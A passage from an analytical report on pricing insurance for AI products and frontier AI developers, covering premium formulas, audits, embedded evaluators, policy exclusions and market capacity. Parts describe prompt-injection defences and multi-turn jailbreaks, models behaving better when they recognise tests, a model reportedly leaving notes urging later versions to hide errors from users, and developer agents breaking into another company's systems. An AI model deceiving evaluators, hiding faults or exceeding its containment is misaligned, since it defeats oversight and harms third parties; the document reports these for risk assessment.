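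Trout also expects AI risk to involve fewer hostile attackers than cyber risk, unless AI systems themselves scheme against their developers. That may be true of chatbot errors, but it is less true of frontier AI liability, where some of the largest possible claims would follow from criminals or terrorists misusing a model. Insurers would then face the same problem as in cyber insurance, where attackers look for weaknesses that the last test missed.

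## Audits and tests of AI systems as evidence for a price

Cyber insurers receive tens of thousands of claims a year, so they can check whether companies with good security scans claim less often. Insurers of AI systems have far fewer claims to learn from. Trout and colleagues point out that a claim can take a year or more to affect an insurer's prices, while AI systems change within months. They want insurers to test the system a customer is using now and use the results in place of claims data.

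### A price built from tests

Trout and colleagues give this formula, without values for its terms:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Probability is measured per use of the system, and exposure is the amount of use. The other terms adjust the expected loss for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk.

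The probability of failure comes from performance evaluations, in which testers run the system through simulations of its normal work and count the failures. Two products built on the same foundation model can fail at very different rates because their developers gave them different instructions, data and safeguards. Industry-wide claims figures would average over those differences.

To estimate severity, insurers can start with past incidents and with similar mistakes by people. A chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. But future incidents may be more severe than past ones. Trout and colleagues describe how the worst cases became more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

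Insurers also use red teaming to estimate the worst a system could do, for instance whether an attacker can make it leak customer records or send money. A successful attack shows that a loss is possible, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Hard limits on what the system can do are a better guide to the maximum loss. One design, CaMeL, keeps the user's commands separate from any text the agent reads, so that hidden instructions in a web page cannot take control of the agent. Filters that look for suspicious text are easier to get around.

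Another limit, the "rule of two", lets an agent do at most two of three things: read untrusted content, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. Leung and colleagues think companies should fix systems that combine untrusted content, private data and outside communication before insurers cover them.

Exposure is the easiest term to measure because the foundation model's supplier already counts its customers' requests. The supplier also knows which version of the model they use and whether they have switched off its content filter. Insurers could ask the supplier for these records with the customer's agreement.

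### Pricing a customer-service agent

Suppose a bank's customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year. In 10,000 simulated conversations, it makes 20 serious errors, such as quoting the wrong fee or refunding the wrong person. One error in 50 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000. The insurer takes off 20% because an employee approves large refunds, then adds 50% for the financial sector and 20% for accumulation risk.

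| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 1,000,000 × 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Claims a year | 2,000 / 50 | 40 |
| Expected loss | 40 × $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Employee approves large refunds | × 0.8 | $160,000 |
| Financial sector | × 1.5 | $240,000 |
| Accumulation loading | × 1.2 | $288,000 |
| 10% profit margin | / 0.9 | $320,000 |

The real premium would be higher because the formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. An insurer also has to avoid counting the same factor twice. If employees were already approving refunds during the test, the error rate reflects that safeguard, and the 20% discount would count it again. The sector adjustment would also be double counting if the $5,000 came from claims against banks.

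With only 20 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.12% to 0.31%, which would put the premium between about $200,000 and $490,000. Ten times as many tests with the same error rate would narrow the range to about $280,000–$370,000. But no number of simulated conversations can show how many customers would bring a claim after an error. If 1 in 200 would, rather than 1 in 50, the premium is $80,000. The insurer would find this out fairly soon, since it would expect 40 claims in the first year and get about 10.

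Applied literally, the formula also cuts the accumulation loading too much for safety measures that do nothing about common faults. If the bank halves its agent's error rate, the formula halves the whole premium, including the loading. But a fault in the foundation model could still hit the bank and the insurer's other customers at the same time, so the insurer would need nearly as much capital as before. In the earlier $200 million layer, where the insurer held full capital, halving the probabilities cut the price by only about 4%.

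Trout and colleagues say the uncertainty is greatest for accumulation. Among other tests, they recommend deliberately corrupting one agent's output to see whether the agents working with it catch the error or spread it. This could show how far a failure spreads inside one company, but not how many other companies would suffer from the same fault.

### The same formula for a frontier model

| Input | Customer-service agent | Catastrophe caused by a frontier model |
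|---|---|---|
| Probability | Failures in simulated conversations | No direct measurement |
| Severity | Past incidents and red teaming | Invented scenarios |
| Exposure | Number of conversations | Total use is a poor guide |
| System features | Permissions and safeguards | Safeguards and security, with unknown effects on losses |
| Sector | The customer's industry | No single industry |
| Accumulation | An extra charge for shared faults | Most of the risk |

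Ordinary sampling cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose people have 10 billion conversations a year with a developer's model, and the model could lead to a disaster by giving a criminal decisive help in just one of them. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 30 billion test conversations without such a failure, three times the model's annual use, to show that it would happen less than once a year on average.

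Testers look for dangerous abilities directly, for example by asking an AI model to carry out parts of a cyberattack in a closed environment. This shows whether the model could help an attacker. The insurer also needs to know how many people will attempt attacks, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do.

A model's total use is weak evidence on these questions. Trout and colleagues report that in November 2025 Anthropic caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its model Claude against dozens of targets. The campaign must have been a tiny share of Claude's traffic.

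Weil would base a developer's premium on the computing power used to train its models, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely it deploys the models. Insurers would charge more where the risk was hard to assess, so developers could save money by being more open. These three measures could help an insurer decide which of two developers is riskier, but not how much more to charge that developer. A model trained with ten times the computing power may be more dangerous, but insurers have no claims record to show whether they should charge 10% more or ten times as much.

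### Audits of AI products and developers

An auditor can also examine things that no test of the model covers, such as who can switch off its safeguards. AIUC-1 is one standard for such audits, for companies that use AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, maintains the standard and revises it every quarter. To be certified, a company must reach set scores in standard tests, which it repeats each quarter.

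Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives, and disclose that three of them work for the company behind it. The differences are clearest for hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. AIUC-1 requires outside testing and specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards but doesn't require them, and the international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and that companies have to keep up with its changes. ISO 42001, by comparison, will probably be revised about every five years.

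The test scores are more useful to an insurer than the certificate, because it can charge a company that barely passed more than one that did very well. But AIUC-1 covers how businesses use AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Even if the bank's customer-service agent got an excellent result, an insurer would learn almost nothing from it about the liability of the frontier developer whose model the agent runs on.

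*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the developers themselves. Brundage works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits, and his co-authors include Trout, Weil and employees of organisations that test AI models. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm there before its release.

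The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, an insurer has to allow for the possibility that a developer with a clean audit has hidden something important.

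Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. An insurer could copy those conditions into the policy. If an auditor approved a developer's safeguards assuming that the developer monitors its internal agents, the developer would have to tell the insurer before switching the monitoring off, and the insurer might then raise the premium.

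### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until autumn 2026, outside reviewers often worked from documents the developer had written. For example, the nonprofit METR assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The report relied on internal tests and a staff survey that readers could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

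In September, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. The announcement also says that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

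Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work under these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

OpenAI followed in November with four pilot projects, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the companies' announcements with details from NDTV, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

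| Developer | Evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with access like that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine controls | Agreed models, periods and employees only |
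| OpenAI | METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests | Tests after initial training only |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what the company promised, at least for one evaluator. OpenAI's pilots are much narrower than Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and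 that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the four groups good choices but agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge.

This work could improve some of an insurer's estimates. The earlier fault tree for an attack on a payments company included a 10% chance that the developer's monitoring would miss the criminals. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors. If such a test showed that the monitors miss 30% of similar activity, the estimated annual chance of the claim would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%. The insurer would still have to guess how often capable criminals try.

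An insurer would also want to see what the public reports leave out. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that OpenAI can limit the evidence published to support them. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings, so an insurer would at least know that something was missing. The reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to refuse cover when they knew that information was missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to a developer's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. A developer that wanted several hundred million dollars of cover could also show the reports to its insurer under a confidentiality agreement.

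Both developers chose their own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories chose their own auditors before the trial. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to please the developer.

### From test scores to probabilities

Some researchers have tried to link a model's test score to the damage it might cause. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a pilot study of cyberattacks in which experts compared attackers helped by language models with a baseline probability of 25% for attackers without such help. They concluded that the models of early 2025 helped attackers slightly, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would help them meaningfully.

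SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, supported a larger project. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method. Each model breaks an attack into steps. Experts estimate how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. The researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their estimates, and asked language models to simulate experts.

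Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, a quarter of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victims $2 million. The attacks cost victims $100 million a year. A new AI model attracts ten more groups and raises the success rate to 35%, which raises the annual cost to 60 × 4 × 0.35 × $2 million = $168 million. The model has added $68 million of harm a year.

A liability insurer also needs to know what share of that harm a court would make the developer pay. If the share is 10%, the expected claims are $6.8 million a year, and if it is 1%, they are $680,000. The SaferAI models estimate harm to victims, so the insurer would have to ask lawyers about that share.

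The estimates for each step may look reasonably precise and still produce a very uncertain total. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of the four numbers behind the $100 million is within a factor of three of the truth. The researchers combine such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each number and multiplies them, thousands of times over. If the errors are independent and each number is as likely to be too high as too low, the 90% range for the total runs from about $11 million to $900 million. The average is about $240 million (assuming a lognormal distribution), because the high outcomes raise it more than the low ones reduce it. An insurer that used the central estimate of $100 million would charge less than half the expected loss.

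The range is even wider if experts who exaggerate one step tend to exaggerate them all. Extra simulated experts may not help much, because fifty answers from one language model come from the same training data and are probably closer to one person's opinion than to fifty people's.

Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, too blunt to price a particular product. Benchmarks are also hard to use for frontier risks because, once a model solves every task, its successors get the same perfect score however much more capable they are. An insurer could then use the same probability for models that pose very different risks.

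### Does a better score mean a smaller loss?

A score depends on how the testers ran the test. Trout and colleagues note that a model that first refuses a harmful request will often comply by the tenth message. Even if each message had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who sent ten would succeed about 10% of the time. Two developers with equally safe models could therefore report very different failure rates if one tests single messages and the other tests long conversations. An insurer should compare only scores from the same test, preferably one it chose.

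The AI system may also behave better during a test than in normal use. Factories could once send Underwriters Laboratories a better product than the one they sold, and tests of AI models can be misleading in a similar way even when the developer doesn't intend it. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may act differently when they detect a test, according to UA.News. OpenAI also reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

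Suppose a model causes a serious failure in 1% of normal tasks but only 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.28%, and a premium based on that rate will be less than a third of what it should be. Running more of the same tests would make the insurer more confident in the wrong number. Records of real use are better evidence. Apollo Research is examining OpenAI's models both in tests and during internal use to see whether they undermine controls.

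Even an accurate test result may be out of date before a one-year policy ends. Estimates cited by Trout and colleagues suggest that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continues, an agent limited to four-hour tasks at the start of the policy could be replaced by one that can complete 32-hour tasks by the end. Even with quarterly tests, the latest agent could handle tasks about two-thirds longer than the last tested agent could.

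Weil thinks ordinary annual policies can cope with this. The policy would cover the developer's whole business, and the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that define it, which anyone could then copy and modify). Insurers already adjust workers' compensation premiums at the end of the year, when they learn the employer's actual payroll. A model's abilities are harder to verify than payroll, though, and raising the premium after a change would not undo it if, for example, the developer had already released a model's weights.

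The best way to check whether a test predicts losses would be to compare its results with later claims, as researchers did for car crash ratings and cyber scans. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn which tests predict losses by auditing their early customers often and tracking who claims. This should be possible for business AI agents, but there are too few frontier developers for such a comparison. Suppose 1.5% of business customers with good scores claim each year, and 2.5% of those with poor scores. An insurer with about 3,100 customers in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. Until insurers have made such comparisons, their discounts for good scores will depend on judgement.

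### The incidents of 2026 as pricing evidence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An insurer estimating the chance of a catastrophe would count this as a near miss, but it was also an ordinary liability incident, because a developer's AI had intruded on another company. The agents were OpenAI's own, so a premium based on customers' use of its products would not have reflected the risk.

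Weil argues that weakened safeguards and failed containment, which led to the breach, would also play a part in the worst AI disasters. If so, preventing incidents like this one should also make a catastrophe less likely, which gives an insurer good reason to insist on better containment. But the insurer can't infer from the breach how likely a catastrophe is, because many things could have kept the breach from becoming one.

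The number of such incidents is also in dispute. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The alleged incidents may vary widely in seriousness.

Suppose all 80 incidents happened in one year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using up a $200 million policy. The expected loss for that year would be $16 million. If only 20 were serious, it would be $4 million. If all 80 were serious but each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would be $160,000. As in the earlier near-miss example, the judgement of how close each incident came to disaster affects the expected loss more than the count does.

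Some of the 80 may also have had the same cause. If one flaw in OpenAI's containment led to 60 of them and the company has fixed it, those 60 are of little use in predicting next year's total. An embedded evaluator could check whether the fix works. An insurer that had only the total might charge for a danger that no longer exists, or assume that a fix had worked when it had not.

Insurers also need to avoid penalizing developers for finding problems. Suppose one developer has 50 serious incidents a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 100 and detects 20%. They report 45 and 20 incidents. If the insurer charges by the number of reports, the more dangerous developer pays less than half as much, and the safer one could save money by monitoring less. An evaluator could stage harmless incidents at both companies, without warning the staff who monitor the agents, and measure what share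 they catch. Dividing each developer's reports by its detection rate would then give the insurer estimates of 50 and 100.

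## What the AI insurance market covers, excludes and charges

Most insurance that would pay for an AI failure today is silent coverage, in policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. General liability policies cover accidents in broad terms, so they also cover new kinds of accident until insurers add an exclusion, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

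National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that invents an important detail when writing up a doctor's consultation, and the patient dies of a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the malpractice insurer should pay as usual. If the note went straight into a prescription order, the insurer might argue that no professional had made a mistake. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the buyer's favour. Trout says brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations.

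Insurers sometimes price silent losses without knowing what caused them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses and pays $30 million a year in claims. Its customers' chatbots then cause another 50 claims of $40,000 each, or $2 million. The actuary would see claims rise by about 7% and raise next year's premiums to match. Businesses without chatbots would pay the increase too, so the premium would give nobody a reason to use a safer chatbot. A catastrophe that has not happened yet would not appear in the claims, so premiums set this way would not account for it.

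Existing policies would pay little after a catastrophe anyway. Trout says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer might use the infrastructure exclusion to refuse the claim in the earlier example, where criminals shut down a payments company. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If a data breach at a technology company leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

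### The exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which National Law Review describes:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for physical injuries and damaged property that result from generative AI. It also removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
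- CG 40 48 removes only that last category, so physical harm stays covered.
- CG 35 08 removes claims for physical harm from the separate cover for products and completed work.

If a manufacturer's chatbot defames a competitor, either of the first two exclusions would remove the manufacturer's cover for the claim. CG 40 48 would not remove cover for a fire caused by AI-written instructions for one of its heaters. Insurers are currently concerned about defamation. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary in Google's search results contained a false claim that the state attorney general had sued Wolf River.

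Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for any claim "arising out of" the use of AI "by any person or entity", which could include a supplier's use. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that "arising out of" can reach losses with only an incidental connection to AI. If a delivery driver hits a pedestrian on a route that an AI system planned, an insurer could try to use such wording to refuse the claim. But a definition of AI that covers even predictive text may be so broad that a court finds it ambiguous and makes the insurer pay.

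By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. That is about 48 per state, but the number of insurers involved could be far smaller than 2,369. If each form is counted once per state, an insurer that filed all three standard forms in 49 states would account for 147 exclusions, and 16 such insurers would account for nearly the whole total.

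Insurers may also file an exclusion without using it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents and professional services, that insurers could apply to AI claims. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that traditional policies still cover many AI losses.

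The filings are therefore good evidence that insurers want the option to withdraw cover for AI, but weak evidence of how much cover has disappeared. That amount could change quickly as policies come up for renewal. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar exclusions in policies that protect directors and professionals, and the Insurance Services Office is considering an exclusion for AI agents. The broker Marsh has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to buy elsewhere if the insurers impose AI exclusions.

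### Policies written for AI

Leung and colleagues found 14 insurance products that affirmatively cover some AI risk. This table combines their descriptions of the main ones with details from AI Central and the Wall Street Journal.

| Insurer | What it offers to cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Poor model performance and other model errors, with limits of up to $50 million |
| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims at small and medium-sized businesses |
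| Armilla | Hallucinations and broader AI liability |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property claims and technology errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act, if the customer can show that it followed the Act's governance rules |

Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, so they counted a product as covering hallucinations if the insurer said so on the product's web page. They treat their count as an upper limit because the contract may cover less than advertised.

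Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, mainly against drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from its training data. Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 95% of fraud when the insurer tests it on past transactions, and the policy covers the additional losses if that rate falls below 90%. If criminals then attempt $100 million of fraud and the detector catches 85%, the bank loses $15 million. The insurer pays $5 million of that, because the bank would have lost $10 million at a 90% rate. The insurer can test the detector before setting a price, and both sides can measure its later performance without a court having to decide who was negligent.

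Liability policies for AI errors depend on claims by other people, so they are harder to price. Insurers often base them on simulations that measure how often the system makes mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which began selling publicly in July 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's market, can draw on the quarterly tests behind its AIUC-1 certificate. Armilla launched its own Lloyd's-backed cover in April 2025. HSB, formerly Hartford Steam Boiler and now owned by Munich Re, started selling AI liability policies in March 2026. Its examples of possible claims include water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide.

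Almost all of this cover is for businesses that use AI, and some of its terms would suit a frontier developer badly. Bloomberg Law found policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. A policy that listed only a developer's public models would not have covered OpenAI's internal agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model produces its answers, so the black-box exclusion could remove nearly everything the developer wanted to insure.

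### What developers could owe

Anthropic warned in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the "capacity or expertise" to insure the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review). It also said it might be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

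The warning doesn't show that insurers have turned Anthropic down, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning is still useful because it distinguishes a lack of money from a lack of knowledge, and an insurer with plenty of capital might still not know what to charge.

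Anthropic already owes more than the new policies could pay. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used to train its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that the company paid $300 million of this in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount. It adds that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses with no upper limit.

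OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports disagreement about the figure. At $300 million, the cover would be six times Munich Re's largest policy and a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

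Self-insurance has become more realistic as developers have grown richer. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing the prospectus, reports that by June 2026 the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, together more than six times that liability. But The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company has also promised to spend $475 billion on computing over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If a disaster ended its revenue, victims might have to compete with its cloud suppliers for the cash.

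A $50 million policy would add less than 0.04% to the $131.7 billion that Anthropic had on hand, so its main value to a company like that is in reassuring regulators and investors. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major developers partly for this purpose, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to cover it. But the insurer has only judged that it can afford to lose $50 million, and it has little reason to study losses beyond that amount.

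Insurance could also make executives less willing to have safety problems written down, because a written report could give an insurer grounds to deny them cover. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability, because of a problem reported internally under the industry's voluntary safety agreement. He meant this to help enforce the agreement.

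### Reading the quoted price

The best available indication of the price of catastrophic cover comes from Trout's conversations with insurers. He reports that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year. He also reports that insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million of cover.

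If the whole premium went to claims, and every claim used up the full policy limit, these prices would imply one such claim every 10 to 17 years. But part of the premium is a capital charge. The next table assumes that investors require a return of 8% a year and ignores expenses.

| Capital held | Capital charge | Annual chance of a full claim, at a 6% price | Annual chance of a full claim, at a 10% price |
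|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| A quarter of the limit | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Half the limit | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| The full limit | 8% | Less than zero | 2% |

The impossible figure in the last row means that an insurer with full capital could not earn an 8% return at a 6% price, even if no accident ever happened. An insurer that quoted 6% must therefore have needed less capital or accepted a lower return. With full capital, a 6% price implies a 1% annual chance of a claim if investors require a 5% return, but only a 0.1% chance if they require 5.9%.

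Other charges lower the figure further. If a policy is priced at 10% of its limit and expenses take a fifth of the premium, 8% of the limit is left. Holding a quarter of the limit as capital takes another 2%, leaving 6% for claims and uncertainty. If the insurer also adds a 50% ambiguity loading, it expects to pay out 4% of the limit a year, equivalent to a full claim every 25 years rather than the one every ten years implied by the price alone. The earlier $200 million layer was priced at 8.75%, in the middle of Trout's range, but its expected loss was only 0.75%.

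The nuclear pool sells $500 million of cover for a site with one reactor for about $1.1 million a year. At Trout's 6–10%, the same amount of AI cover would cost $30–50 million, or roughly 27 to 45 times as much. The nuclear pool can charge less partly because it spreads its capital across sites that rarely fail together and because the law sets which policy pays, so the gap doesn't mean that insurers think an AI disaster is that much more likely than a reactor accident. Trout's range is closer to what some insurers charged for terrorism cover after the 2001 attacks, when capital was scarce and nobody knew how likely another attack was.

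Underwriters gave Trout these prices in conversation and did not have to pay claims at them. Like the underwriters who answered Kunreuther's surveys, they lost nothing if a figure was too high or too low. A signed policy would be better evidence, especially if it stated which disasters it excluded. Cover priced at 6% that excludes cyberattacks on infrastructure could be more expensive, relative to the risk, than cover priced at 10% that includes them.

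### Warnings that help to sell insurance

Many of the most alarming figures about AI insurance come from companies that would profit from selling it. A July 2026 report by AIUC, co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, described insurers' AI exposure as "largely unpriced" and more than 90% silent, meaning that policies neither expressly cover nor exclude it. The report estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, and trillions in wider losses if insurers withdrew and businesses lost confidence in AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

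The critics have reason to doubt what sellers of AI insurance say about demand. In a survey by HSB, which sells AI cover, 91% of businesses planned to use AI at a time when most AI cover was still silent. That weakens the claim by Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, which also sells AI cover, that businesses cannot adopt AI until they know someone has measured and managed the risk. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, an AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, which "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He is well placed to know what developers ask for, but he also has an interest in convincing investors that demand is strong.

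The warnings may be true even though those giving them have an interest in selling cover. Aon gives the same figure for silent cover as AIUC, but as a broker it also earns commissions on new policies. Anthropic's warning about insurers' capacity is harder to dismiss as marketing, because it appeared in a document meant to sell the company's shares.

Insurers could settle part of the dispute by marking every claim in which an AI system played a part. Within a few years, they would know whether silent losses were growing and which policies paid for them. This would test the claim that everyday AI failures are underpriced, but it would provide much less evidence about AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe.

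### Why an insurer might refuse

An insurer might refuse to cover AI because it doesn't know how likely losses are, fears many claims at once, or lacks the capital. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, even from the exclusions themselves. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI is a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims will probably increase. More claims would be a reason to charge more, but not enough reason on their own to exclude AI.

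The insurance industry as a whole has enough money for a $500 million policy, which is about 0.04% of US property and casualty insurers' surplus, but it has so far committed little capital to AI. According to Trout, some airlines and nuclear operators have liability or property policies in the low billions of dollars, and he thinks a company with several such policies could have up to about $20 billion of cover in total. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's broking business, sees too little capacity for every kind of risk that the AI boom is creating, though he says this is changing.

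Accumulation fits the evidence better. Aon's Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, which is about the point where Trout expects supply to fail. Kalinich was concerned about a fault shared by many customers, which an insurer might have to pay for several times over. For example, an insurer might take a $50 million share of a developer's policy and also insure 2,000 businesses that use the developer's model. If a fault used up that whole share and a tenth of the businesses claimed $1 million each under their ordinary policies, the insurer would lose $250 million, five times what it agreed to risk on the developer.

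An insurer in that position could become more willing to cover developers after it excludes AI from its other policies, because it would then know the most it could lose. Nuclear insurers have had this advantage since the 1950s, and cyber insurers moved in the same direction when they replaced silent cover with separate policies. The exclusions of 2026 could eventually make frontier developers easier to insure, though they leave other businesses with less protection in the meantime.

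Ignorance probably matters too, as it did for the reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed. Researchers could find out how much each reason matters by asking insurers to quote for different versions of the same $300 million developer policy. Some insurers, chosen at random, would see a full, unredacted audit. Others would be told that they had no other policies exposed to the developer's model, or that outside investors would supply most of the capital. The change that produced the most new offers would best indicate why insurers now refuse.

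## Who should assess and carry frontier AI liability

Trout reports that insurers probably wouldn't sell a developer much more than $500 million of cover, far less than a catastrophe could cost. Lawyers, researchers and insurance companies have proposed ways to fill this gap. Their proposals differ in who examines the developer, who loses money if the examiner is too generous, and who pays when a disaster costs more than the policy limit.

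### Licensed verifiers

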